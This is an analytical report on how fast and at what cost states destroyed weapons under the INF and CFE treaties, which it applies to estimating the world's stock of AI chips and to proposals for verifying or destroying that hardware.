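Russia, Belarus and Ukraine had not finished their reductions when the CFE deadline passed in November 1995, and all three had complained about the cost. Belarus finished about 13 months late. Russia did not destroy the last of the tanks it had promised to scrap until June 2003, more than seven years late. Ukraine was late mainly because it could not agree with Russia on who owned the weapons, and cost had little to do with the delay.

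### The weapons east of the Urals

In 1989 and 1990, before the CFE Treaty was signed, the Soviet Union moved about 57,300 tanks, armored vehicles and guns east of the Urals, outside the treaty area. This was legal, but the Arms Control Association's *Russia Finishes Destroying Tanks* notes that the Soviet Union would otherwise have had to destroy most of these weapons.

The Soviet military also transferred 6,289 weapons to naval infantry, coastal defense and other forces that it said the treaty did not cover. It reportedly relabeled several army divisions as naval units, according to Nichol's *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty* (1995), a US Congressional Research Service report. The United States and many other countries stopped work on ratifying the treaty until the Soviet Union made amends.

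It did so on 14 June 1991 with two pledges. The first, a political pledge with no legal force, was to destroy or convert 14,500 of the weapons east of the Urals (6,000 tanks, 1,500 armored vehicles and 7,000 guns) by the end of 1995. NATO had no right to inspect this work and could monitor it only by satellite. The second pledge, which was legally binding, required the 3,738 extra reductions for the naval infantry and coastal defense forces.

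Meeting the first pledge on time would have required about nine reductions a day for four and a half years. Russia inherited the pledge and did very little at first. By December 1994 it had completed only 14.1 percent of the pledged reductions, or about 2,050 items. By then it had also made 7,464 reductions west of the Urals, where the treaty was legally binding and foreign inspectors counted them.

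Russia had ten sites for those western reductions, according to FAS's *Cost of TLE Reductions* (TLE stands for treaty-limited equipment), and they probably had spare capacity. But the army could use them for tanks in Siberia only if it paid to move the tanks west.

About six weeks before the deadline, General Dmitri Kharchenko told the Joint Consultative Group, the treaty's standing committee in Vienna, that Russia could not afford to finish destroying the weapons. According to FAS's *Destruction Commitments East of the Urals*, he asked for an extension to December 1998. He argued that the weapons threatened nobody because weather and neglect had already ruined them.

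Wallner reports that Russia put the cost at about 30 million marks (around $20 million) and had by then reduced 2,500 of some 8,000 tanks and armored vehicles. That is about 5,500 marks for each of the remaining 5,500, less than half of what the United States paid per weapon in Italy. If the money was also meant to cover the guns, the cost per weapon was even lower. Russia was short of money in 1995, but it was also paying for a war in Chechnya and could probably have found $20 million if this pledge had mattered more to it.

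### Decay as a method of reduction

At the treaty's first review conference, in May 1996, the other states accepted a new date of 2000 and looser standards of proof. According to the Russian statement in FAS's *Final Document of the First Conference to Review the Operation* (1996), Russia could count weapons it destroyed or converted in ways that left visible evidence, and weapons it had already destroyed if it produced documents for them. It could also count tanks and armored vehicles that it parked outdoors with their hatches and engine covers open so that the weather would ruin them. Vehicles already derelict counted too, once foreign experts had seen them. The experts could come only by invitation and at their own expense, and they would examine a random sample of the open-hatched vehicles before Russia took them away for scrap.

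Under another clause, if Russia could not destroy all 6,000 tanks in time, it could make up a shortfall of up to 2,300 with extra armored vehicles and destroy the remaining tanks later. The timing would depend on the tanks' service life and "the availability of financial resources". Wallner calls this arrangement a novelty, and the conference chairman felt it necessary to state that it did not affect other arms control obligations.

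The reference to service life is hard to reconcile with Kharchenko's argument, since a tank ruined by the weather has no service life left. Russia apparently wanted to keep at least some of these tanks until they wore out, which suggests military reluctance as well as a lack of money.

| Date | Items counted toward the pledge | Share of 14,500 |
|---|---|---|
| December 1994 | About 2,050 | 14% |
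| November 1995 | About 5,000 | About a third |
| March 1997 | 8,859 | 61% |
| 2000 | 14,500, with armored vehicles replacing some tanks | 100% |

The jump during 1995 is hard to explain, because FAS describes the pace that year as low. Russia may have reported earlier reductions late, or it may have started counting vehicles that had deteriorated on their own.

SIPRI's figures for March 1997 show that Russia was slowest with tanks. It had reduced 1,837 armored vehicles, more than the 1,500 it had promised, and 4,289 guns (61 percent of the number promised), but only 2,733 tanks (46 percent). The figures do not separate vehicles that crews cut up from vehicles that decayed. Western teams visited some of the sites, which SIPRI says allowed them to verify that Russia was keeping to its terms.

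*Conventional arms control* (Lachowski and Sjögren, 2004) reports that Russia met the overall commitment by 2000 and announced in June 2003 that the number of tanks destroyed had reached 6,064. NATO confirmed this. Russia had destroyed an average of 1.5 tanks a day since March 1997, a slower rate than that of the single contractor at Buccino.

The breakup of the Soviet Union had left some of these weapons in other countries. Jamestown Foundation's *Compliance Roundup* describes close to 10,000 mostly outdated tanks awaiting scrapping in Siberia, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Turkmenistan, and quotes Kharchenko as saying that the three Central Asian states lacked the means to destroy theirs. But Kazakhstan accounted for only 230 tanks in the final total, less than 4 percent, along with 708 armored vehicles. Scattered ownership therefore seems to explain little of the delay in destroying the tanks.

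### Each state paid for its own reductions

Unlike the NATO members, the former Warsaw Pact states had no common fund, and each had to pay for its own reductions.

Complaints about the cost began almost immediately. In August 1992 Ivan Oleynik, a Ukrainian deputy defense minister, said that destroying a T-54 tank cost more than 7,000 rubles and an armored personnel carrier more than 4,000. At that summer's exchange rate of well over 100 rubles to the dollar, destroying a tank cost less than $70. Ukraine had to destroy 2,450 tanks and 2,222 personnel carriers, so the total at Oleynik's prices was about 26 million rubles, or less than $260,000.

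Belarus later estimated that its 3,758 reductions would cost $33 million, or about $8,800 each, close to the $8,500 that the United States paid in Italy. This estimate and Oleynik's are too far apart to describe the same thing. Oleynik may have counted only labor and cutting gas at Soviet-era prices, while Belarus may have used Western prices because it wanted Western governments to pay. Both governments were asking for relief and had reason to make the burden sound heavy, so neither estimate is a reliable unit cost.

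The treaty states could most easily help by allowing cheaper procedures. In December 1992 Germany, Russia and Belarus joined Ukraine in asking for one. The following April, Russian warrant officers demonstrated new methods to foreign observers at a base outside St. Petersburg. They disabled a tank's drive system on one side instead of both, and cut only partway through the turret ring and gun barrel. The Joint Consultative Group accepted these methods. In June it approved a German proposal to crush lightly armored vehicles in a large compactor, and later that year it let Poland use its wrecking ball on artillery.

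It is unclear how much these changes saved per vehicle, but they showed that part of the cost came from the treaty's rules, which the states could relax without donor funding.

Other help was small. NATO ran a training course and a seminar, according to GAO. The United States also planned to spend about $300,000 on computers, software and training so that six former Soviet republics could join the treaty's communications network, and Britain was doing the same for Azerbaijan. This spending addressed late notices, but $300,000 would have paid to destroy only about 35 tanks at the Italian price.

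### Belarus stops work

Belarus, a country of 10 million people, received more than 9,200 weapons when the former Soviet republics divided the arsenal in May 1992. It set up four reduction sites, including two at Lesnaya and Stan'kovo, where Soviet crews had cut up missiles and launchers under the INF Treaty a few years earlier.

Belarus's economy collapsed in 1992 and 1993, and the country asked the United States for money from the Nunn-Lugar program, which paid for disarmament in the former Soviet Union. The United States did not respond, because it did not want to set a precedent of paying to destroy every successor state's tanks. Belarus then proposed a voluntary support fund for all the treaty states, but only Russia and Ukraine actively backed it. At the 1996 review conference, the fund was listed among the topics that delegates had discussed.

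In March 1994 Belarusian officials warned that they might have to declare force majeure, meaning that circumstances beyond their control prevented them from complying. Later that month US Defense Secretary William Perry committed $5 million each to Belarus and Ukraine for their CFE reductions. The $5 million was only 15 percent of what Belarus said it needed, but the work continued for the rest of the year.

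On 23 February 1995 President Alexander Lukashenko suspended all reductions, calling their cost "economically unjust". He also blamed NATO, though the Federation of American Scientists says the real reason was money. Within days, a deputy foreign minister said Belarus would resume if it received enough funding immediately. According to Wallner, Belarus also said it would rather sell its surplus tanks than pay to destroy them.

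No money came that spring or summer. German foreign minister Klaus Kinkel visited Minsk in late August. FAS says he made no commitments, but Wallner says he gave assurances of financial support. On 28 September Lukashenko announced that work had resumed because Germany and the United States had agreed to increase their aid, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Belarus Resumes Destruction of Conventional Arms*.

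By then Belarus could not catch up. It still had 548 tanks, 446 armored vehicles and 88 aircraft to reduce, according to FAS. The aircraft figure is probably too high, because Belarus declared 335 combat aircraft that November, only 41 above its limit of 294.

The treaty states publicly named Belarus as non-compliant on 17 November. Ten days later Belarus submitted a plan to finish by 26 April 1996. By that spring it had about 130 tanks and 104 armored vehicles left to dispose of. It had disposed of about 760 in a little over five months, or between four and five a day, while its full obligation had required an average of three a day over 40 months. The four sites could evidently destroy equipment fast enough once the government wanted them to, although exports account for part of the 760. Hungary, for example, announced in April 1996 that it was buying 100 T-72 tanks from Belarus at a reduced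 price.

Belarus also missed the April date but had finished by 1 January 1997, according to SIPRI. The Belarusian Foreign Ministry's *Conventional Arms Control and Confidence- Security-Building Measures* lists 1,773 tanks, 1,341 armored vehicles and 130 aircraft as destroyed. These total about 500 fewer than the 3,758 in Belarus's cost estimate, and exports probably explain some of the difference.

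Belarus was firmly promised cash for destruction itself, but there is no clear evidence that either the United States or Germany paid it. The Moscow Times' *Belarus Sets Example* quotes Ashton Carter, a US assistant defense secretary, as saying that the United States and Belarus would soon sign an agreement for $5 million to destroy conventional weapons. Wallner says Belarus had received its first technical assistance by October 1995.

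### Ukraine and the Black Sea Fleet

Ukraine finished its ordinary reductions around the deadline. Its defense ministry expected to destroy the last surplus tanks by 31 October 1995, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Ukraine Complying with CFE*. In November, Ukraine declared 4,026 tanks against a limit of 4,080, and it was also below its limits in the other four categories.

By January 1997, Ukraine had reduced none of the 1,228 tanks, armored vehicles and guns that made up its share of the naval pledge, according to SIPRI's figures. The weapons belonged to forces connected with the Soviet Black Sea Fleet, which Russia and Ukraine both claimed, and Russian marine and coastal defense units were still based in Crimea. Ukraine could not cut up the weapons while their ownership was in dispute. The two countries divided the fleet in November 1997, and the Arms Control Association reported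 that they were then expected to complete the reductions. It is hard to establish when Ukraine did so.

Like other states, Ukraine could also exclude weapons from the treaty limits by declaring that they were awaiting export. The number it declared in this category rose from zero in 1992 to more than 700 in 1997.

### Lack of money and lack of will

Romania was poor too, and a year before the deadline it had almost as many reductions left as Russia. But in November 1995 it declared 1,375 tanks, exactly its limit, and it was below its limits for artillery and armored vehicles. Some Eastern European governments wanted to join NATO and the European Union, and FAS says that complying with the treaty helped them pursue those goals. Belarus had no such incentive. It really was short of money, but suspending its reductions was also a way to bargain, and it brought new promises of aid.

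Russia's two pledges allow a closer comparison, because they date from the same day and Russia had to pay for both. By January 1997 it had completed its full share of the legally binding naval pledge, 2,510 weapons, half of them outside the treaty area. Two months later it had completed only 61 percent of the political pledge. The naval pledge was much smaller and so easier to afford, but Russia also chose to finish it first, and the legal obligation probably influenced that choice.

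## What set the pace and the price in these cases

Russia fulfilled its legally binding pledge years before its political one, so the pace of destruction did not depend on money alone. The table compares that case with the others. Costs are in 1990 dollars, and American consumer prices are now about two and a half times as high.

| Program | Items | Sites | Items per day | Unit cost, 1990 dollars | Inspector-days per item | Who paid | Main cause of delay |
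|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet INF missiles, 1988 to 1991 | 1,846 | 6, plus 2 for launchers | 1.7 overall; 2.1 at Saryozek | No reliable figure | About 7 | Soviet Union | None; on time |
| American INF missiles, 1988 to 1991 | 846 | 3, plus 1 for launchers | 0.8 overall; at Davis-Monthan 0.5, or about 13 on cutting days | $267,000 (Pershing); $46,000 (cruise missile) | About 8 | United States | None; on time |
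| All CFE reductions, 1992 to 1995 | About 50,000 | Perhaps a few dozen in the East; West unknown | About 41 overall; 14 at Dabrowa Gornicza for three days | No overall figure | Up to 0.9 | Each owner; NATO members had a shared fund | Ownership disputes, lack of money |
| American tanks at Buccino, 1993 | 632 | 1 | 2.2 | About $8,000 | No separate figure | United States | None; paid extra for speed |
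| Germany, 1992 to 1995 | 7,200 to 10,300 | No full list | 7 to 10 overall; about 2 at Rockensussra | At least $5,400 to $7,700 | No separate figure | Germany | Too few plants at first |
| Belarus, 1992 to 1996 | 3,200 to 3,800 | 4 | About 2 overall; about 1 per site in early 1996 | About $8,000 (its own estimate) | No separate figure | Belarus, with aid promised | Lack of money |
| Russian pledge east of the Urals, 1991 to 2000 | 14,500 | Unknown | About 4 | About $3,100 (its own estimate) | No regular inspection | Russia | Low priority, lack of money |

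Some of these figures are rough. The estimate for inspecting American missiles assumes that each of the 64 Soviet visits involved ten people for ten days. The missile costs assume that the Army and Air Force's $128 million is in 1990 dollars, because most of the work was done around then. Belarus and Russia produced their estimates while asking for help or more time.

### Cost per tonne

| Item | Approximate weight | Cost per tonne, 1990 dollars |
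|---|---|---|
| Pershing missile (average of both types) | 6.3 tonnes | $42,000 |
| Ground-launched cruise missile | 1.2 to 1.5 tonnes | $31,000 to $38,000 |
| M-47 tank | 45 tonnes | $180 |

The weights are standard published figures. Harahan gives nine tons for the last Pershing II stage burned in Texas, but that is too heavy for one stage and is probably the weight of the whole missile.

Destroying a missile cost roughly 200 times as much per tonne as destroying a tank. Destroying a Pershing cost almost six times as much as destroying a cruise missile, but the difference per tonne was at most about 40 percent. Missile costs may have risen roughly in line with weight, although two types are too few to be sure. Both missile figures probably include the cost of destroying some launchers, so destroying the missiles alone would have cost less.

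Destroying a tank can make money. Defence Blog's *NATO announces Leopard-1 tank recycling results* reports that a NATO agency dismantled 483 Leopard 1 tanks and earned about $6,500 on each for the owning country, after paying for labor, transport and hazardous waste. Crews had to handle 22 kilograms of asbestos per tank, along with batteries and old fuel. Each tank yielded more than 24 tons of metal, so the profit was about $270 per ton. The net cost of destroying a tank therefore depends heavily on the scrap market and on who keeps the metal.

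### Did deadlines set the pace?

Both INF parties destroyed their last missiles in the final four weeks of the treaty's three-year limit. At Buccino, the contractor cut up the last tank on 12 November 1993, one day before the Defense Department's target date, according to GAO. This timing suggests that deadlines set the pace, but crews would also have finished just in time if officials had chosen the dates to match how long the work would take.

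Changes of speed within a program are better evidence. The former Warsaw Pact states went from 15 reductions a day to 56 as their first deadline approached. Greater capacity could explain that rise, since crews were gaining experience and the treaty states had approved faster methods, but it can't explain why the pace then apparently fell to about eight a day in early 1994 and rose to about 75 before the next deadline. These figures are uncertain, and because states reported their reductions in batches, some of the swing may reflect the timing of reports. Still, the sites probably didn't lose most of their capacity and regain it within a year.

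The cruise missile program also had time to spare. A map in Harahan describes one cutting session a month at Davis-Monthan, with about 40 missiles and launchers per session. At that rate, the Air Force would have needed a little over 14 months to eliminate the 443 missiles and 123 launchers, but it took 30.

Germany completed its CFE reductions more than five months before the deadline, and the US Army finished eliminating its Pershing 1As almost five months early. Germany was paying to store and guard its surplus, which gave it a reason to hurry apart from the treaty. Deadlines therefore did not set the pace alone, but the early finishes are further evidence that the sites could have met tighter deadlines.

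According to Richter, West Germany, East Germany, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Bulgaria also had short-range missiles that the INF Treaty did not cover, and governments destroyed them unilaterally between 1991 and 2002, without INF inspections. The last ones were destroyed about 11 years after the American and Soviet missiles. Each government chose its own timing, so these dates are weak evidence of how long the work took, but they do show how long destruction can be delayed without a shared deadline.

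### What caused delays

The main causes, roughly in order of the time lost, were these:

- Russia gave low priority to the weapons east of the Urals and apparently wanted to keep some of the tanks. It destroyed the last of the promised tanks more than seven years late.
- Ukraine and Russia disputed the ownership of the Black Sea Fleet's ground weapons, which delayed Ukraine's naval reductions by more than a year. Other ownership disputes dragged on too. FAS reports that in November 1994 the former Soviet republics' declared liabilities were still short of the original Soviet obligation by 539 tanks and 1,394 armored vehicles.
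- Belarus stopped work for seven months, mainly for lack of money, and finished about 13 months late.
- Germany had few plants that met its environmental laws and had to wait for firms to build more. New sites can be expensive. The Congressional Budget Office allowed $10 million to $100 million for building destruction sites under the treaties it studied.
- The INF Treaty's rules on moving missiles and waiting for inspectors caused pauses of weeks rather than years.
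- Weather limited the burning of Pershing II motors in Colorado, according to the same map in Harahan. The Army could also burn motors in Texas, and it still met its deadline.

The longest delays came from politics and money. Physical limits mattered most at the start, before the plants were built. Environmental rules could have become a serious limit if the United States had needed to burn thousands of motors instead of those from a few hundred missiles, but the INF record doesn't show whether they would have.

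### Why the observed rates are minimums

The pace of a program depends on whichever of three limits is lowest:

rate achieved = the lowest of (what the sites can handle, what the schedule requires, what the owner will pay for)

Each rate in the table is a minimum for the site's capacity. If the schedule or the budget limited the rate, as seems to have happened in most of these cases, the site could have destroyed weapons faster.

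The Eastern CFE states could work at two to almost three times their average pace for months at a time. They averaged about 28 reductions a day over the 40-month reduction period, but managed 56 a day for one quarter in 1993 and perhaps 75 a day for more than four months in 1994.

The fastest rates at single sites are a poor guide to sustained rates, because the figures for Davis-Monthan and Dabrowa Gornicza leave out preparation. Buccino's 2.2 tanks a day is more useful because one contractor kept it up for more than nine months. That figure is a minimum for the possible pace, since the contractor was working to a set date and had already agreed to go faster for about a fifth more money.

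None of this guarantees a minimum pace for a future program. A government that lacks money or doesn't want to give up its weapons can destroy them more slowly than its sites could. Russia destroyed an average of only 1.5 tanks a day east of the Urals from 1997 to 2003, although it had a very large number left to destroy.

### Constant watch and spot checks

INF inspectors watched crews destroy a few hundred dangerous missiles at each major site, while CFE inspectors usually checked tens of thousands of mostly inert machines only before and after crews cut them up. The INF treaty therefore involved more inspections per weapon. Zellner and Dunay count about 3,000 CFE inspections of all kinds and 58,000 weapons eliminated, or about 19 weapons per inspection. The two INF parties carried out about 650 inspections of all kinds for 2,692 missiles, or about four missiles per inspection.

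The time inspectors need to watch weapons being destroyed depends on how quickly crews get through a batch. If ten Soviet inspectors watched 26 missiles being cut up over a two-day weekend at Davis-Monthan, they spent about 0.8 inspector-days on each, slightly less than the CFE estimate, though some visits probably lasted longer. This suggests that constant watching does not always require the roughly eightfold increase in inspection work per item shown in the table. Inspectors spend little time per item if the owner prepares the items first and then destroys many of them at once.

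Spot checks can also cover nearly everything. In the first year of the CFE Treaty, American inspectors saw 94 percent of the equipment that the former Warsaw Pact states reduced, according to GAO.

### What the programs had in common

Both treaties began with declarations and baseline inspections, which set a total to measure progress against. The states in the Caucasus had no agreed total, so it was hard to judge whether they had complied.

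Governments owned all the weapons. A defense ministry could order its own units to hand over their tanks without compensating anyone. Private companies were involved mainly as contractors or as the operators of inspected factories, and they made inspection more expensive. The Congressional Budget Office put the cost of disruption at $100,000 to $5 million for a factory, including compensation for lost output, compared with no more than $1 million for a military base.

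Much of the equipment was surplus, particularly under the CFE Treaty. According to the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces, reunification brought in more than 15,000 large weapon systems while Germany was required to cut its troops to 370,000. Many of these weapons were worth little. *Coping with Surplus Weapons* lists offers for East German equipment, including one that priced T-55 tanks at $10,000 each and the newer T-72s at $200,000. Cutting up a tank cost about $8,000. The lost sale was worth slightly more than that for a T-55 and about 25 times that for a T-72. The cost of destroying a valuable weapon is therefore mostly the value of the weapon itself.

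The American INF missiles were an exception. They were modern weapons from programs that had cost about $6 billion, and the United States still destroyed them on time. A government may destroy valuable assets if it believes it is getting something worth more in return, in this case the elimination of the Soviet SS-20s.

For the United States, inspection and management cost more than destruction under both treaties. Management costs also lasted longer under CFE. GAO put the cost of destroying and transferring CFE equipment at $25.8 million in fiscal year 1992, but only $0.6 million over the next two years. Annual management costs rose from $10.2 million to a projected $15.5 million over the same period.

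That balance does not hold for every treaty. For START, the treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, the Congressional Budget Office expected destruction to make up about 60 percent of the one-time cost: $260 million to $1,090 million out of $410 million to $1,830 million. It assumed the United States might have to destroy up to 1,000 missile silos and 2,000 missiles, as well as bombers and submarine sections. START turned out not to require destroying missiles, so nobody tested the full estimate.

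## How many AI accelerators exist, and who proposes destroying them

No government has declared its AI accelerators the way the INF and CFE parties declared their weapons, and most chipmakers do not publish how many they sell, so the best public counts are estimates. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that the five largest designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei) had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by the end of 2025. That is about 400 times the number of weapons that the CFE states reduced by their deadline.

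### Chips and H100-equivalents

A count of chips says little about computing power, because the newest chips are many times faster than the oldest ones still in use. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* therefore also converts every chip into H100-equivalents, using the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, as the unit:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak speed of the chip ÷ peak speed of an H100)

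Peak speed here means the number of 8-bit operations per second listed on a chip's specification sheet. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The measure is only a rough guide to real performance, which also depends on other things.

The stock at the end of 2025 was about 20 million H100-equivalents, of which about 16 million were in operation, according to Epoch AI. This total matched the number of physical chips by coincidence, and the two figures now differ.

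The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were less than a year old at the end of that year. Josh You finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that growth continued throughout 2026, the world added about 33 million H100-equivalents that year.

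The number of physical chips has to come from other figures. Google's partner Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, or 2 million H100-equivalents, in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter ending 25 October 2026 but gave no chip count. Computing hardware has made up 80 to 85 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in recent years. At that share, and at the $38,000 to $49,000 that Epoch AI estimates for a recent Nvidia chip, the quarter's sales come to 1.8 million to 2.4 million chips, or somewhat fewer if the newest model costs more.

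The two companies together were therefore shipping 2.6 million to 3.2 million chips a quarter, or 10 million to 13 million a year. They shipped fewer earlier in 2026, but Amazon, AMD and Huawei also sold chips, so 10 million to 13 million is a reasonable guess for the whole industry's output that year. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, the average for Broadcom's recent TPUs, that would be 25 million to 33 million H100-equivalents, in line with the growth trend.

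| | Physical chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Sold by the end of 2025 | About 20 million | About 20 million |
| Added in 2026 (rough estimate) | 10 to 13 million | 25 to 33 million |
| Sold by the end of 2026 (rough estimate) | 30 to 33 million | 45 to 53 million |

Factories are thus turning out around 30,000 AI chips a day.

### How far off the count could be

In most of Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. Its estimates are most reliable for Nvidia and least reliable for Amazon.

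Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, made one of the few disclosures that can be used to check the estimates. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation (which includes the H100) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding sales to China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. These figures are close for an outside estimate, but the difference for Blackwell alone is 460,000 chips. An inspector who had only such estimates could not tell whether an owner had hidden a few hundred thousand chips, so a treaty would need the manufacturers' sales records.

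An agreement to destroy AI chips would also need to define a chip. Huang's figure of 6 million for Blackwell counts separately the two pieces of silicon in each package. The CFE states had a similar problem with the turretless personnel carriers at Trencin.

Epoch AI's totals leave out gaming graphics cards, which some people use for AI, and the chips of most smaller designers. They start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the others, and they do not subtract chips that have worn out or been thrown away. Early chips and retired ones hardly affect the total computing power, since most of it comes from new chips. They affect a physical count more, because an old chip with a tenth of the power of a new one is still one item to find and destroy.

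### Who owns the chips and where they are

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total, with almost 4 million of them from its own TPUs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the combined share of all Chinese companies at just over 5 percent, less than that of any of the five.

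OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the hardware that five leading developers used in December 2025.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3 to 2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0 to 2.5 million |
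| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8 to 1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6 to 1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.55 to 0.7 million |

These add up to 6.1 million, less than two-fifths of the computing power then in operation. Destroying every chip that the leading developers used would have left most of the stock intact, and the developers could have rented replacements. A program to limit AI development would have to cover the cloud companies' whole fleets, including chips now used to select advertisements or answer search queries. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that some clusters also have outside investors or serve as collateral for loans. An order to destroy those clusters would affect the investors and lenders as well as the companies that run them.

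Seventy-two percent of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report these shares in *The Epoch Brief*, using customs records. The Chinese share is about twice that in the ownership data, which track who bought the chips rather than where they went and leave out smuggled chips. It is unclear how much of the gap these differences explain.

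Smuggling matters to a treaty because nobody who holds smuggled chips has an incentive to declare them at a baseline inspection. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that smugglers shipped more than 100,000 Nvidia chips to China in 2024. That is about half a percent of the world's stock, but half as many chips as the world's largest AI computer contained in March 2025.

A treaty between only the United States and China, modeled on the INF Treaty, would leave out the 18 percent of computing power in other countries. If the same share applied at the end of 2025, those countries had about 3.6 million H100-equivalents, twice what OpenAI was using. A treaty would therefore need dozens of members, more like the CFE Treaty, even though two states hold most of the stock.

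How many buildings hold the chips is less clear. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers 500 large systems and finds that the biggest in March 2025, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had 200,000 chips and needed 300 megawatts, as much power as 250,000 households use. A hundred sites of that size would hold 20 million chips. But the large data centers that Epoch AI has located contain only a minority of the world's stock, and the rest could be in hundreds or thousands of smaller ones. A site like Colossus is impossible to hide because of its power supply, but an eight-chip server draws about 10 kilowatts and could run in an ordinary office building.

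### What a chip weighs and how to identify it

The weights below are manufacturers' published figures, except for the silicon, whose weight follows from its area and the standard thickness of a wafer.

| Unit | AI chips | Approximate size | Weight | Weight per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare silicon of an H100 | 1 | 8 square centimeters | 1.5 grams | 1.5 grams |
| H100 on a plug-in card | 1 | 27 × 11 centimeters | 1.2 kg | 1.2 kg |
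| Nvidia DGX H100 server | 8 | 36 × 48 × 90 centimeters | 130 kg | 16 kg |
| Nvidia GB200 NVL72 rack | 72 | 2.2 meters tall, 60 centimeters wide | 1,360 kg | 19 kg |

Most H100s in large data centers are on flat modules rather than cards. Eight modules share a board, and each has its own heat sink. Nearly all Blackwell chips come in liquid-cooled racks of 72, and Nvidia has kept that format for its newest system, the Vera Rubin NVL72.

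If all 20 million chips sold by the end of 2025 were in servers or racks like these, the equipment would weigh 320,000 to 380,000 tonnes. The tanks that the CFE states reduced weighed about twice as much in total, at roughly 40 tonnes each. Removing the chips first would cut the load to about 24,000 tonnes, based on the weight of a card. The silicon that does the computing would weigh about 30 tonnes, less than one M-47 tank.

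That silicon sits in a sealed package with stacks of fast memory. The package carries almost all of the server's value for AI, since the rest is ordinary processors, power converters, cooling parts and network equipment that an owner can buy again. A skilled workshop can also move a working package to a new board. An elimination procedure would therefore have to break the package itself, not just the server around it. The INF Treaty required cuts away from the assembly joints for the same reason. Owners could keep the racks, cables and pumps, much as the CFE states kept the engines of their aircraft.

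A working chip is easier to identify than a tank. An Nvidia data center chip has a serial number on a label and a unique identifier that software can read. Since the Hopper generation, each chip also contains a secret cryptographic key, set during manufacture, that lets it prove its identity to a remote computer. A cheater could swap labels, but copying the key would be very hard.

However, inspectors cannot read the electronic identity of a broken chip, so they would have to read it while the machine was still running and then keep the chip in sight until the crew destroyed it. CFE inspectors could match the serial number on a severed hull to their list weeks later, but shredded silicon has no serial number. Inspectors would have to rely on labels alone to count chips that had already failed.

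### Who proposes destruction

Detailed plans to destroy most of the world's AI chips on an agreed schedule are hard to find. The best-developed proposal for an AI treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit. It relies mainly on limits and monitoring.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the size of AI training runs and ban research that leads toward superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They would check compliance by tracking chips and verifying how owners use them. The restrictions would last until development could go ahead safely. People would keep access to current AI applications, which rules out destroying the whole stock of AI chips because those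 applications run on them.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues that such strong measures are needed because, if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe. On that view, a treaty has to work everywhere, and a few tens of thousands of undeclared chips could defeat it.

Both the treaty draft and its predecessor cite arms control as a precedent. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes its mechanisms as "grounded in historical precedent". In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) also used past arms control agreements as analogies. Declarations, baseline inspections and inspectors at factory gates all carry over to a monitoring treaty, but elimination, which the INF and CFE figures measure, does so only if the parties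 decide to get rid of chips.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has also called for destruction as a punishment. He wrote in *Time* magazine in March 2023 that governments should be willing to bomb a data center that defied an international ban. The INF and CFE records have no bearing on that proposal, because an airstrike needs no agreed procedure and nobody counts the destroyed chips afterwards.

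In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* in September 2026. The bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy an AI system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Other advanced AI development would pause until a new federal agency had rules in place. The agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the "destruction" of artificial superintelligence, but the bill does not use that word about chips.

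Since the bill defines superintelligence as an AI system, this means deleting software. Deleting a model leaves the chips that trained it, and the owner could use them to train another. The bill would rely on penalties to prevent that, including up to 20 years in prison. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, the bill would also direct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Those agreements could cover hardware, but the sponsors' description does not promise that. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called the bill's support in Congress unclear.

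The argument for destroying chips rests mostly on the weaknesses of the alternatives. Destruction is hard to reverse, and inspectors have to verify it only once, without judging what a program is for.

### Monitoring, switching off and halting production

People who prefer monitored use want to keep the benefits of AI while preventing the most dangerous training. They would leave the chips in place but have inspectors or built-in controls check how they are used, because a chip used to answer medical questions could later help train a much stronger model. Owners would lose far less than if they had to scrap their chips, so they should be more willing to declare them.

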